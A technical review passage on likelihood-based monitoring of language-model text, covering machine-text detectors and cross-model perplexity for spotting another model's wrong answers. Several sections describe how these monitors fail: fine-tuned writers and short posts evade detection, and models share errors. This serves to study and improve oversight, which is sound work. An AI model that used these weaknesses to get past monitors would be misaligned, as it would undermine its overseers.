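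Training may change a model's predictions mainly in a few places. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a version trained by reinforcement learning. In text generated by combining the two models, they preferred different next tokens at only about 4% of positions. One of these was the opening word, where the trained model usually writes "Alright". Across 16 responses to a problem, the trained model averaged 3.2 distinct openings and the base model averaged 15.6. Two models can agree on the most likely token and still give it different probabilities, so the 4% figure doesn't measure how much their scores differ.

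Reinforcement learning does not always make a model worse at predicting text. *RLP* (2025) describes training that rewards a model for generating thoughts that help it predict text. The trained model had lower perplexity on Wikipedia articles than the base model. The effect on prediction therefore depends more on what the training rewards than on whether it uses reinforcement learning.

### How much of a chat model's score is habit

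High surprisal under a chat model may mean only that the model would have answered differently. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) gives an extreme case, in which models choose among 30 numbers. The chat version of Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters gives 17 a probability of 0.997, while the 1-billion-parameter version gives 15 a probability of 0.991. If the smaller model scores the larger one's "17", the surprisal is at least 6.8 bits, compared with 4.9 bits under a model that gives every number equal probability. Both numbers are equally good answers, and the base models did not indicate which number each chat model would favour.

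Even so, instruction-tuned scoring models have found errors in other models' answers, which would be hard to explain if their scores reflected nothing but habit. A formula in Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, shows how both can be true. Take a multiple-choice question $x$ whose right option is $c$, written as the string $y$, and let $F$ be the event that the model answers with one of the options at all. The surprisal of the right answer is then

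$$-\log p(y \mid x) = -\log p(F \mid x) - \log p(c \mid F, x) - \log p(y \mid c, F, x)$$

An answer's surprisal has three parts, which come from the format, the choice of the right option, and the exact wording. A chat model that normally begins with a friendly sentence may give a bare "Paris" high surprisal because of the format, even though it assigns Paris a much higher probability than the other options. The format part is the same for every option, so comparing the options under one model cancels it out. A monitor reading free text usually has a single answer and no list of alternatives, so it can't separate the three parts this way.

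The choice between base and chat models also depends on the detector. Liu and colleagues' method needs both. The detector in *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026) compares each token's probability given all the preceding text with its probability given only the preceding token. Replacing Falcon-7B with its instruction-tuned version narrowed the gap between the average scores of human and machine text from 4.50 to 3.13. A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean more mistakes, because the scores may also be less spread out.

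### Different tokenisers and a common unit

*Objective vs. Search* (2026) notes that per-token perplexity is biased against tokenisers that produce shorter sequences. Suppose two models each give a text a total surprisal of 24 bits, so they predict it equally well. If the first model's tokeniser splits the text into 10 tokens, the mean is 2.4 bits per token and the perplexity is 5.3. If the second's splits it into 8 tokens, the mean is 3.0 bits per token and the perplexity is 8. Even if the second model predicted the text better, with a total of 22 bits, its perplexity would be 6.7, still higher than the first model's.

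The usual remedy is to divide the total surprisal by the number of bytes in the text, since that number does not depend on the tokeniser:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{-\log_2 p(\text{text})}{\text{bytes}} = \frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{bytes}} \times \text{mean surprisal per token in bits}$$

If the text above is 40 bytes long, both models get 0.6 bits per byte when the total is 24 bits, and the second gets 0.55 when its total is 22 bits. Software often reports the mean surprisal in nats, and dividing the result by $\ln 2$ then converts it to bits, as in the formula in *Byte Language Models* (2026).

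*TokEval* (2026), a set of tests for tokenisers, warns of two mistakes in counting the bytes. The first is dividing by the whole document's bytes when the model has read only the first half, which would make the score look about twice as good. The second is counting the bytes after the tokens have been turned back into text, instead of in the original, because some tokenisers do not reproduce the original exactly.

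Bits per byte corrects for the number of tokens, but Schaeffer and Koyejo show that the tokeniser still affects the score. They consider untrained models that give every token in the vocabulary the same probability. A larger vocabulary means fewer tokens per byte but more bits per token, and the two effects don't cancel. On English web text, a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens gave the best score. Scores from two released tokenisers with 200,000 tokens each differed by 0.88 bits per byte. Because a tokeniser learns common strings from data, even an untrained model scores ordinary text better than text made of rarer strings.

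They also prove that no metric can have three desirable properties at once when untrained models with different tokenisers make different predictions:

- Only the true distribution gets the best expected score.
- Models that give every text the same probability get the same score.
- Untrained models tie.

Bits per byte has the first two properties. It is the right unit for comparing how well models, together with their tokenisers, predict a text, but it may be a poor guide to which model is more capable. In an experiment with 85 tokenisers and otherwise similar models, the correlation between bits per byte and test results ranged from +0.02 on grammar to −0.30 on school mathematics. A strong link would be near −1. In a separate comparison of 49 trained models, most of the difference between tokenisers came from the bits needed to predict the format, which do not affect which option a model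 chooses.

To get a log-likelihood ratio, one can subtract one model's total log-likelihood from the other's even if their tokenisers differ, provided both totals cover exactly the same text. Comparing the models token by token requires both to split the text into the same tokens. A base model and its chat version usually have the same tokeniser, which makes them a convenient pair for this comparison.

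### What the chat template does to the probabilities

A chat model receives a conversation as one string of tokens, built by a program called a chat template. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the template gives each message a role, such as user or assistant, and wraps it in special markers. At the end, the template adds a marker that opens the assistant's turn, which cues the model to reply. Different models use different templates.

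The markers for the user's and assistant's turns are part of the context, so they change the probability of everything after them. For example, "idk, can u just fix it" is a likely message from a user but an unlikely reply from an assistant. The score estimates how likely the model would be to reply with the text when it is in the assistant's turn, and how likely a person would be to type it when it is in the user's turn. Standard instruction tuning trains the model only on the assistant's tokens, so its predictions for the user's turn get less direct training. Changing the turn can also change a judge model's verdict on the same text.

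Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, measured perplexity on messages that real people had sent to ChatGPT. This table gives their results when the context had no description of what the user wanted and when it had a short one.

| Model | No description | With description |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, base | 37.7 | 29.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 98.3 | 48.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 26.1 | 16.1 |
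| Llama 3 8B, chat | 26.2 | 21.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on user messages | 5.6 | 4.3 |

Here the chat models did better than the base models, the opposite of what Li and colleagues found on conversations. The format is a plausible reason, because a base model's training data contains little text with role markers. That would also help explain why the larger base model did so much worse than the smaller one. The model trained on user messages started from the base version, and Naous and colleagues got worse results when they started from the chat version. So the base model's high perplexity does not mean it had learned less about how people write.

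A user's first message and the assistant's reply are also hard to compare under one threshold. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) reports that base versions of Gemma 2, Mistral and Llama 3 gave prompts a lower average log-probability per token than responses. The model scores the prompt with no preceding text and the response with the prompt as context. A threshold set on responses would therefore flag too many harmless prompts.

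Markers after the text also affect the probability of its next word. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025), the user asks the model to toss a coin, and the assistant's turn contains the unfinished sentence "I tossed a coin and it landed on". The standard template would put an end-of-turn marker after "on", and the model would then predict the start of another turn instead of "heads" or "tails". The experimenters removed the marker. With an essay or a web page, the problem is what comes before the text. The monitor often has no prompt to put in the user's turn, and without one, machine text can look much less predictable than it was to the model that wrote it.

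## Using likelihoods to tell machine text from human text

Detecting machine writing is the most thoroughly tested use of likelihoods on text from another source. In a typical experiment, researchers collect human texts, give a language model the first 30 tokens of each, and let it write a continuation. They then check how well a score separates the machine versions from the originals.

The simplest detector computes the mean log-probability per token and flags any text above a threshold. *DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested this on five models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters, scoring each model's text with that same model. The average AUROC across the models was 0.83 for news articles, 0.82 for Wikipedia paragraphs and 0.95 for short stories. On news, the AUROC was 0.86 for the smallest model, GPT-2, and 0.77 for the largest, GPT-NeoX.

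These conditions favour the detector, since the scoring model also wrote the machine text. Even so, the score depends on the subject as well as the writer. A routine weather report has a high likelihood whoever wrote it, and an odd story has a low one. Later methods therefore compare each text with alternatives on the same subject.

### Scoring altered copies of the text

DetectGPT makes the alternatives by altering the text itself. The program hides random two-word spans until it has hidden 15% of the words, and T5, a model trained to fill gaps, writes replacements. The program makes about 100 copies this way and scores each one. For a text $x$ with copies $\tilde{x}_1, \dots, \tilde{x}_k$, the result is

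$$d(x) = \log p(x) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log p(\tilde{x}_i)$$

A model tends to write text that is close to the most probable wording, so most small changes make it less probable and $d$ is large. Changes to human text can raise or lower its probability, so $d$ should be closer to zero. The changes have to be sensible, because random words would lower the probability of any text.

Mitchell and colleagues also divided $d$ by the spread of the copies' scores, which typically added about 0.02 to the AUROC and raised the averages to 0.97 for news, 0.92 for Wikipedia and 0.97 for stories. The AUROC on news stayed above 0.8 even after they replaced nearly a quarter of the machine text to imitate human editing. The drawback is that the scoring model must run separately on every copy.

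### Fast-DetectGPT's standardised score

Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, avoid the extra passes by changing one token at a time. At each position they keep the real preceding text and ask which other tokens the model might have chosen there. A single pass already gives the probabilities of all those tokens. The score is the text's log-likelihood minus the mean for the sampled alternatives, divided by their standard deviation:

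$$d(x) = \frac{\log p(x) - \tilde{\mu}}{\tilde{\sigma}}, \qquad \tilde{\mu} = \sum_{i}\sum_{v} p(v \mid w_{<i}) \log p(v \mid w_{<i})$$

Here $\tilde{\sigma}^2$ is the variance of the alternatives' log-probabilities, summed over all positions. In this version, one model supplies both the alternatives and the scores, but a second model can supply the alternatives instead. The new method took 233 seconds on a set of news articles that took DetectGPT about 22 hours.

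Since $-\tilde{\mu}$ is the scoring model's total entropy along the text, the numerator is log-likelihood plus entropy. This adjusts for how hard each position was to predict, but it uses the scoring model's entropy, which may be very different from the writer's.

A high score means that the writer favours likely tokens more strongly than the scoring model's probabilities imply, so text sampled directly from those probabilities does not score high. In the two-symbol language from earlier, P writes A with probability 0.9. For texts of 100 symbols, the writer that always chooses A scores 3.3 under P, P's own text averages 0, and the writer that chooses A 80% of the time averages −3.3.

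Bao and colleagues found that human text scored around 0 and machine text around 3. Text-generation software often discards unlikely tokens before choosing the next one, which would raise the scores of machine text. Mitchell and colleagues found that text generated this way was slightly easier to detect with DetectGPT. Chat training should have a similar effect, since it makes a model's output less varied.

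Fast-DetectGPT had an average AUROC of 0.989 when each of five open models scored its own text, compared with 0.955 for DetectGPT. Bao and colleagues could not use ChatGPT or GPT-4 to score their own text, so they used two older open models, GPT-J and GPT-Neo. With these, Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.962 on ChatGPT's text and 0.906 on GPT-4's, compared with 0.936 and 0.821 for plain log-likelihood. On ChatGPT's short stories, it had a recall of 87% at a false positive rate of 1%.

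### The missing prompt

A detector usually receives a text without the prompt that produced it. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) call this the capybara problem in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*. They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist, and got a passage about "Dr. Capy Cosmos" and his research on black holes. Those words are easy to predict from the request, but a scoring model that doesn't have the request assigns a low probability to a capybara doing astrophysics. A detector based on perplexity therefore classifies the passage as human writing.

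The usual experiments mostly avoid this difficulty because their prompts are ordinary openings of articles or stories. If the scored text includes the opening, the scoring model has the prompt as context.

Binoculars, their detector, uses two closely related models to estimate how hard the text would be for any model to predict. Let $p$ be the probabilities from Falcon-7B-Instruct, a chat model, and $r$ those from its base model, Falcon-7B. The score is

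$$B = \frac{-\sum_i \log p(w_i \mid w_{<i})}{-\sum_i \sum_v r(v \mid w_{<i}) \log p(v \mid w_{<i})}$$

The numerator is the text's surprisal under the chat model. The denominator is the average surprisal, under the same model, of tokens drawn from the base model at the same positions. Divided by the number of tokens, the numerator is the log-perplexity and the denominator is what Hans and colleagues call the log cross-perplexity. The two models must share a tokeniser.

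The capybara passage had a log-perplexity of 2.20, well above the average for both human and machine text. Its Binoculars score was only 0.73, which implies a denominator of about 3.0. Binoculars classifies text that scores below 0.901 as machine-written, so it classified the passage correctly. DetectGPT misclassified it as human-written.

Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT compare almost the same two quantities, but Binoculars divides one by the other, while Fast-DetectGPT subtracts. Neither method recovers the prompt. The denominator in Binoculars is large where the models spread probability across many possible next tokens, as may happen after a strange sentence. It helps little where both models give one word a high probability but the prompt called for another.

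Hans and colleagues' detector caught over 90% of ChatGPT's news articles, stories and student essays at a false positive rate of 0.01%. It also caught 92% of GPT-3's and about 90% of GPT-4's replies in a separate collection of responses to varied instructions. Asking a Llama 2 chat model to write like a pirate lowered recall by only 1%. In languages that Falcon handles badly, such as Urdu, the detector missed much of the machine text but rarely mistook human text for machine text.

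### When the scoring model is not the writer

Mitchell and colleagues tested DetectGPT on all nine pairings of three generating models and three scoring models, and it did best when each model scored its own text. In Bao and colleagues' tests on text from five models, scoring with a model other than the one that generated the text lowered DetectGPT's AUROC from 0.955 to 0.874. Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC fell much less, from 0.989 to 0.968.

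The loss depends heavily on the scoring model. In *When Less is More*, Han, Xu and Cai (2026) tested a similar set of writers with GPT-2-XL as the substitute. Fast-DetectGPT fell from 0.988 to 0.852, and plain log-likelihood fell from 0.873 to 0.713.

Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) give the most detailed comparison in *When Detection Fails*, and they made the task harder in a realistic way. They imagined someone flooding social media with posts on a political subject. The machine texts came from two Llama 3 models, with 1 and 8 billion parameters, and from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They also fine-tuned each model on 800 or 2,000 real tweets, which cost between 3 cents and 26 dollars per model. This table shows Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC, with one column for each scoring model. "Tuned" means the version fine-tuned on 2,000 tweets.

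| Writer | GPT-2 | Llama 1B | Llama 1B, tuned | Llama 8B | Llama 8B, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 0.851 | 0.879 | 0.661 | 0.531 | 0.507 |
| Llama 1B, tuned | 0.555 | 0.702 | 0.772 | 0.584 | 0.549 |
| Llama 8B | 0.855 | 0.717 | 0.592 | 0.750 | 0.659 |
| Llama 8B, tuned | 0.592 | 0.650 | 0.661 | 0.689 | 0.796 |
| GPT-4o | 0.631 | 0.711 | 0.528 | 0.670 | 0.560 |
| GPT-4o, tuned | 0.507 | 0.534 | 0.509 | 0.514 | 0.491 |

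Tweets from three of the four Llama models were easiest to detect using the probabilities of the model that wrote them. For the fourth, the ordinary 8-billion-parameter model, GPT-2's probabilities separated its tweets from human ones much better than the model's own did. No scoring model did much better than guessing on tweets from the tuned GPT-4o.

Likelihoods from a model closely related to the one that wrote the text were poor at detecting it. When the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 800 tweets scored text from the version trained on 2,000, the AUROC was 0.672. The original model, which was not trained on the tweets, did slightly better at 0.689. So an overseer who knows that somebody has fine-tuned a Llama model on tweets cannot expect to detect its text by fine-tuning another one.

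Plain log-likelihood beat Fast-DetectGPT on the ordinary models' tweets. With the larger Llama model scoring, it had an AUROC of 0.978 on that model's own tweets and 0.913 on GPT-4o's. The scoring model's entropy alone, which is computed without using the token that actually appears, reached 0.933 on GPT-4o's tweets. These tweets apparently contain long predictable stretches, and Fast-DetectGPT discards most of the evidence by correcting for predictability, although the same correction helps with the capybara.

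### Detection rates for short tweets

Dawkins and colleagues also report recall at a false positive rate of 1%. Their figures are for short English tweets on 11 controversial topics, including abortion, Brexit and the war in Ukraine. The human tweets date from before March 2022, and they removed links and mentions of other users from all the tweets. To generate the machine tweets in the next table, they gave each model a description of a human tweet's topic and stance and asked for a tweet in casual style.

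The first two methods use the writer's own probabilities, which OpenAI's models did not provide. The trained classifier learned from other tweets by the same writer, and most overseers lack such samples. GPTZero is a commercial detector.

| Writer | Log-likelihood | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars | Trained classifier | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 52.2% | 1.6% | 3.5% | 100% | 77.1% |
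| Llama 8B, tuned | 9.3% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 26.9% | 0.7% |
| GPT-4o | n/a | n/a | 0.2% | 100% | 85.8% |
| GPT-4o, tuned | n/a | n/a | 0.8% | 12.9% | 0.5% |

Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.857 on the ordinary Llama model's tweets but caught only 3.5% of them at this threshold. At the same threshold, its recall on GPT-4o's tweets was below the false positive rate, which is worse than flagging tweets at random.

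These results are consistent with the 90% that Hans and colleagues found. Their documents were longer, and Binoculars improves with more tokens. They also did not test models fine-tuned to imitate a particular kind of human writing. Someone could still reasonably use Binoculars to check articles, but the tweet results don't support using it on single short messages.

People also did badly on the tweets. Paid online workers distinguished GPT-4o's tweets from human ones with 61% accuracy, and only 54% for the tuned version.

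### Whether small models detect better

In *Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues (2023) ran DetectGPT's test with 23 scoring models on text generated by 15 models. On ChatGPT's text, the AUROC was 0.81 with the 125-million-parameter OPT model, 0.58 with the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model and 0.45 with GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. Stopping a scoring model's training early also improved detection.

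Mireshghallah and colleagues explain this by how models score text from generators of different sizes. Their small model gave machine text a higher likelihood than human text for nearly every generator. The large model fitted human text better and gave text from smaller models a lower likelihood, so the gap between machine and human text closed or reversed. This illustrates the earlier point that a model can get better at predicting text and worse at detecting foreign text.

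Later results do not support a general rule. In Dawkins and colleagues' log-likelihood tests, GPT-2 was the worst of the three ordinary scoring models on text from each of the four ordinary text-generating models. The 1-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter Llama models were nearly equal on GPT-4o's tweets, at 0.919 and 0.913. Bao and colleagues chose the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo because it did better than both GPT-2 and the larger GPT-J.

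*Glimpse* (2024) is evidence for larger scoring models. It runs detectors such as Fast-DetectGPT on probabilities from commercial models, which reveal only their few most likely next tokens, by estimating the rest of the distribution. In a comparison by Wong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *kNNProxy*, it had an AUROC of 0.930, and ordinary Fast-DetectGPT had 0.893. The small-model finding seems to hold for DetectGPT with the models of 2023, but it is a weak reason to choose a small scoring model today. (Wong and colleagues add that OpenAI no longer supplies the probabilities that the default version of Glimpse needs.)

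### Attempts to repair the mismatch

If a detector works best with the writer's probabilities, one remedy is to bring the scoring model's probabilities closer to them. kNNProxy does this without retraining the scoring model. It uses a collection of text by the suspected writer or similar models. For each token in the collection, the program stores the token and the scoring model's internal representation of the preceding text.

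When a new text arrives, the program looks up the $k$ most similar stored contexts at each position. The tokens that followed them form a second set of predictions, in which closer matches count for more. The program then mixes these with the scoring model's own predictions:

$$\hat{p}(v) = \lambda\, p_{\text{retrieved}}(v) + (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{model}}(v)$$

A standard detector that uses $\hat{p}$ in place of the original probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.99 across eight commercial models. A competing method, which fine-tunes the scoring model on the writer's text, reached 0.923 in the same comparison.

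The improvement depends on having the right collection of stored contexts. Wong and colleagues warn that contexts from the wrong subject area can mislead the detector, so they keep a separate collection for each area and choose one for each text. An overseer who doesn't know which model wrote a text can't be sure that any available collection resembles it.

SurpMark uses patterns in surprisal rather than its level. Chen and Khisti (2026) noticed in *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen Shannon Divergence* that models often follow a very surprising token with a very predictable one, more consistently than people do. SurpMark sorts tokens by surprisal into a few categories, such as "predictable" and "highly surprising", then counts how often one category follows another to build a small table of transition probabilities for the text.

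The detector compares the text's table $M_T$ with one built from machine texts, $M_P$, and one built from human texts, $M_Q$:

$$\Delta = \mathrm{GJS}(M_P, M_T) - \mathrm{GJS}(M_Q, M_T)$$

GJS measures the distance between two tables by how much each diverges from their weighted average. A low $\Delta$ means the text is closer to the machine reference. Looking one step further back added only 0.008 bits per token for GPT-5-chat and 0.005 for human text, so a table of adjacent pairs is enough. The best number of levels grows roughly as the fifth root of the amount of reference text, so doubling the number of levels requires about 32 times as much text.

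Chen and Khisti compared SurpMark with 13 other detectors, using GPT-2 Large for scoring. SurpMark did best at detecting text from all three commercial models, especially GPT-5-chat. For four of the datasets, however, they built its references from 300 human texts and matching texts by the same model whose text SurpMark had to detect. Part of its advantage may come from these samples of the model's writing, which a plain likelihood threshold does not use.

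Han and colleagues tried the simplest repair, which is to ignore some of the tokens. Their score is the average of each token's surprisal minus the scoring model's entropy at that position, which is Fast-DetectGPT's score without the division and with the sign reversed. They dropped the half of the positions where the scoring model was most confident, as measured by the total probability of its ten most likely tokens.

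With GPT-2-XL scoring, filtering out tokens raised the AUROC from 0.853 to 0.933 for text from five older open models. It lowered the AUROC from 0.822 to 0.792 for GPT-4 Turbo and from 0.877 to 0.840 for GPT-4o. Han and colleagues explain that older models sometimes write surprising tokens where the scoring model is confident, which makes their text look more human. Newer models do this less, so dropping tokens only makes the estimate noisier. Someone monitoring text from an unknown writer therefore can't tell whether the filter will help.

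A more drastic option is to stop requiring the scoring model to be a good language model. In *DetectAnyLLM*, Fu, Guo and Li (2025) train it on pairs of human and machine texts until Fast-DetectGPT's score is near zero for the human text and near a chosen positive value for the machine text. They tested the resulting detector on text from 17 models, 13 of them commercial. Older detectors that had scored above 0.9 on previous tests did much worse on this text, while the new one averaged 0.935 on one half of the benchmark. After such training, the model's outputs no longer estimate how probable a text is, so the method is closer to a trained classifier than to a likelihood test.

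### People whose writing looks like a machine's

All these detectors treat human writing as a single category, but some people write more predictably than others. Someone writing in a second language may use a smaller vocabulary and more familiar phrases. This lowers the entropy of their writing and therefore its surprisal under almost any scoring model.

In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven widely used detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors were almost perfect on the American essays. Liang's thesis, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), reports that the detectors flagged an average of 61% of the TOEFL essays as machine-written, that at least one detector flagged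 89 of the 91, and that all seven flagged the same 18, which had significantly lower perplexity than the rest.

The group then had ChatGPT rewrite the TOEFL essays with word choices closer to a native speaker's. The detectors flagged far fewer of them as machine-written, even though a chatbot had now rewritten them. When ChatGPT simplified the words in the American essays, the detectors flagged more of them.

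Hans and colleagues partly rebut this finding. They ran Binoculars on essays from a website where learners of English ask for feedback, and it correctly classified 99.67% as human, both in the original versions and in versions with corrected grammar. This shows that a likelihood detector need not be biased against learners. Binoculars plausibly avoids the bias by dividing by the cross-perplexity, because simple writing lowers both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio. But the earlier experiment used different essays and changed their vocabulary, which moved the scores, whereas this one only corrected grammar. A school using another detector cannot rely on this result.

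Famous texts cause a different kind of false alarm. The United States Constitution has a Binoculars score of 0.76, well inside the machine range, because language models have largely memorised it. Hans and colleagues tried 11 famous texts, and three fell in the machine range. Ordinary human text scores around 1, while random strings of tokens, which no person would write, averaged about 1.35, even further from the machine range. The detector measures whether a model like Falcon could plausibly have produced the text and labels everything else "human".

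Many texts now have more than one writer. *HACo-Det* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used models to paraphrase parts of 11,200 human documents, making about 36% of the average document machine text, and tested detectors on labeling each word as human or machine. Likelihood-based methods averaged an F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, of 0.462, compared with 0.433 for random labels. Fast-DetectGPT, one of these methods, had an AUROC of 0.507, where 0.5 is chance. A fine-tuned classifier reached an F1 score of 0.831, so the text contained evidence of who wrote each word that the likelihood-based methods missed.

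### Authorship, truth and safety

A company that monitors its own chatbot already knows that a machine wrote every reply. A perfect detector of machine text would flag all of them, including both a correct answer that the United States entered the Second World War in 1941 and a false answer that it did so in 1942. Knowing that a person wrote a text would not show that it is true or safe either, since people also write false and dangerous things.

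Sometimes authorship itself matters. Dawkins and colleagues were concerned with astroturfing, in which someone fakes a crowd of supporters. Every post may state a sincere and accurate opinion, but the person behind them deceives readers by pretending that many people wrote them. Dawkins and colleagues also point out that people use the same models to write clearly in a language they don't know well, so a detector could correctly identify machine text in both cases, and a moderator would still have to work out which is harmful.

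## Using one model's likelihoods to find another's mistakes

A chatbot that has learned something false may give the wrong answer a high probability, so its own probabilities are a poor guide to such mistakes. Gorbett and Jana tested whether a second model's probabilities can pick out wrong answers without anyone labeling them.

### Cross-model perplexity and cross-model entropy

The writer answers a prompt $x$ with a text $y$ of $T$ tokens. The scoring model then reads the prompt and the answer in a single forward pass and writes nothing. Cross-model perplexity is the perplexity of the answer's tokens under the scoring model's probabilities $p$:

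$$\mathrm{CMP}(x,y) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

Cross-model entropy is the average entropy of the scoring model's predictions at the same positions:

$$\mathrm{CME}(x,y) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v} p(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log p(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Two measures from a scoring model can help find mistakes in another model's text. The first is how improbable the writer's tokens are under the scoring model, and the second is how uncertain the scoring model is about which token should come at each position. A high value of either suggests an error.

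In Gorbett and Jana's example of the wrong date, Llama-3-8B generated "1942" and Qwen2.5-7B scored it. Some invented numbers show how cross-model perplexity and cross-model entropy can differ. Suppose the year is one token, and Qwen gives 1941 a probability of 0.95, 1942 a probability of 0.02 and one other year the remaining 0.03. The perplexity is 50, a clear warning, but the entropy is only 0.23 nats because nearly all the probability is on 1941. If the scoring model instead divided its probability evenly among five years, including 1942, the perplexity would fall to 5 and the entropy would rise to 1.61 nats. Perplexity is better at catching cases where the scoring model strongly favors a different answer, while entropy is better at catching questions on which the scoring model is uncertain.

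In longer answers, averaging dilutes the effect of one wrong token on cross-model perplexity, as it does for any perplexity.

In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove a result about this effect for a common type of language model given the task of copying a string of zeros and ones. If the model can copy pieces of one endless pattern with certainty, however long they are, then there are other strings that it copies wrongly even though their average surprisal approaches zero as they get longer. They tried a long row of zeros and the same row with a 1 at the end. Averaging hides the error at the last position, and changing a single symbol in a long input barely alters the model's predictions. A scoring model that checks a long answer against a long document could miss a wrong digit for both reasons.

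One remedy is to score each word separately. *Ask a Local* (2025) compares the perplexities of several specialised models on the same text and gives each word the highest perplexity among its tokens. This also reduces the bias towards tokenisers that split words into more pieces, because the first piece of a word is usually the hardest to predict.

### Results on exam questions, trivia and arithmetic

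Gorbett and Jana used seven instruction-tuned models with between 270 million and 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo families. They tested them on three collections of questions:

- MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and the model answers with a letter.
- TriviaQA has trivia questions that need a short answer. The group ran it both with and without a passage to consult.
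- GSM8K has school mathematics problems, for which the model writes out its reasoning.

They used up to 2,000 questions from each collection and 14 or 15 pairs of models. For the AUROC, the positive cases are the writer's wrong answers.

On MMLU, cross-model perplexity had a mean AUROC of 0.727 across all 15 pairs, compared with 0.595 for the writer's own entropy, and it did better in 12 of the pairs. The next table leaves out pairs in which the scoring model's accuracy was within five percentage points of the writer's. It also includes three methods that don't score the answer's tokens. The first uses the probability the scoring model gives to "Yes" when asked whether the answer is correct. The second checks whether the scoring model's own answer matches the writer's. The third measures how much the meaning varies across ten answers by the writer to the same question.

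| Method | MMLU | TriviaQA, passage | TriviaQA, no passage | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writer's own entropy | 0.586 | 0.719 | 0.774 | 0.584 |
| Cross-model perplexity | 0.749 | 0.679 | 0.761 | 0.623 |
| Cross-model entropy | 0.628 | 0.759 | 0.737 | 0.621 |
| Asking if the answer is correct | 0.518 | 0.510 | 0.526 | 0.603 |
| Second model answers too | 0.756 | 0.782 | 0.789 | 0.898 |
| Writer answers ten times | 0.611 | 0.747 | 0.804 | 0.728 |

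The clearest success came when Qwen2.5-7B scored OLMo-3-7B's answers on MMLU. Cross-model perplexity had an AUROC of 0.896, while OLMo's own entropy had an AUROC of 0.503, no better than guessing. Some of this difference may be due to format rather than knowledge. If OLMo sometimes began its answer with a word instead of a letter, those answers would be marked wrong and Qwen would also give them a very low probability.

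The MMLU result has limited practical use because the answer is a single letter. The pass that gives the cross-model perplexity also shows which letter the scoring model gives the highest probability, so comparing the two models' letters takes no extra computation, and it did slightly better than perplexity (0.756 against 0.749). Likelihoods save computation only when the answer is long. On GSM8K, which has the longest answers here, cross-model perplexity had an AUROC of about 0.62, compared with 0.898 for having the second model solve the problem.

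The writer's reasoning probably explains much of that gap. When the scoring model reaches the final number, the mistaken step is already in its context, so the number that follows from it is easy to predict, whereas a model that solves the problem from the beginning isn't given the mistake. Scoring only the final number doesn't help, because the reasoning is still in the context. In a test with eight pairs, doing so lowered the AUROC from 0.663 to 0.618.

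Asking the scoring model directly was close to useless on three of the four tests. This method scored 0.603 on GSM8K, but that result isn't dependable, because the same method averaged 0.463 in the test with eight pairs. These small models' token probabilities contained information about errors that their direct answers did not.

### Shared errors and unexpected wording

If both models have learned the same wrong date, the method misses the error. It can also flag a correct answer when the scoring model assigns a low probability to the wording, such as "Britain" instead of "the United Kingdom". Gorbett and Jana found cross-model entropy less sensitive to such differences in wording, since it doesn't depend directly on the probability of the chosen word.

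Cross-model perplexity did worst on Mistral-7B's answers to TriviaQA with a passage, scored by Qwen2.5-7B, where its AUROC was 0.42. The two models had almost the same accuracy, 64% and 65%, and Gorbett and Jana attribute the result to similar gaps in their knowledge. Shared gaps alone should only lower the AUROC to about 0.5, though. A value below 0.5 means that right answers tended to get lower probabilities than wrong ones. Mistral's perplexity on its own answers did even worse, at 0.301, so the form of the answers probably contributed. Mistral's own entropy had an AUROC of 0.847, so the second model would have been unnecessary for this pair.

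Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models share mistakes. They took multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, found the questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the two had picked the same wrong option. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models and four options per question, pairs agreed 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random choices among the wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions had ten options, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

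Suppose a writer makes 100 errors and the scoring model also gets 50 of those questions wrong. At the Helm rate, the scoring model would have given the same wrong answer to 30 of them, so its probabilities would raise little suspicion about nearly a third of the errors. With random choices it would be about 17. (Some of the agreement may come from questions whose official answer is wrong, in which case the models are making no mistake.)

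An overseer can partly reduce the overlap in errors by choosing a scoring model from another company. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company, or with the same architecture, shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the analysis accounted for company and architecture. A Google model and another company's model, which have no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. As models improve, they make fewer mistakes, but a second model may be less likely to catch those that remain.

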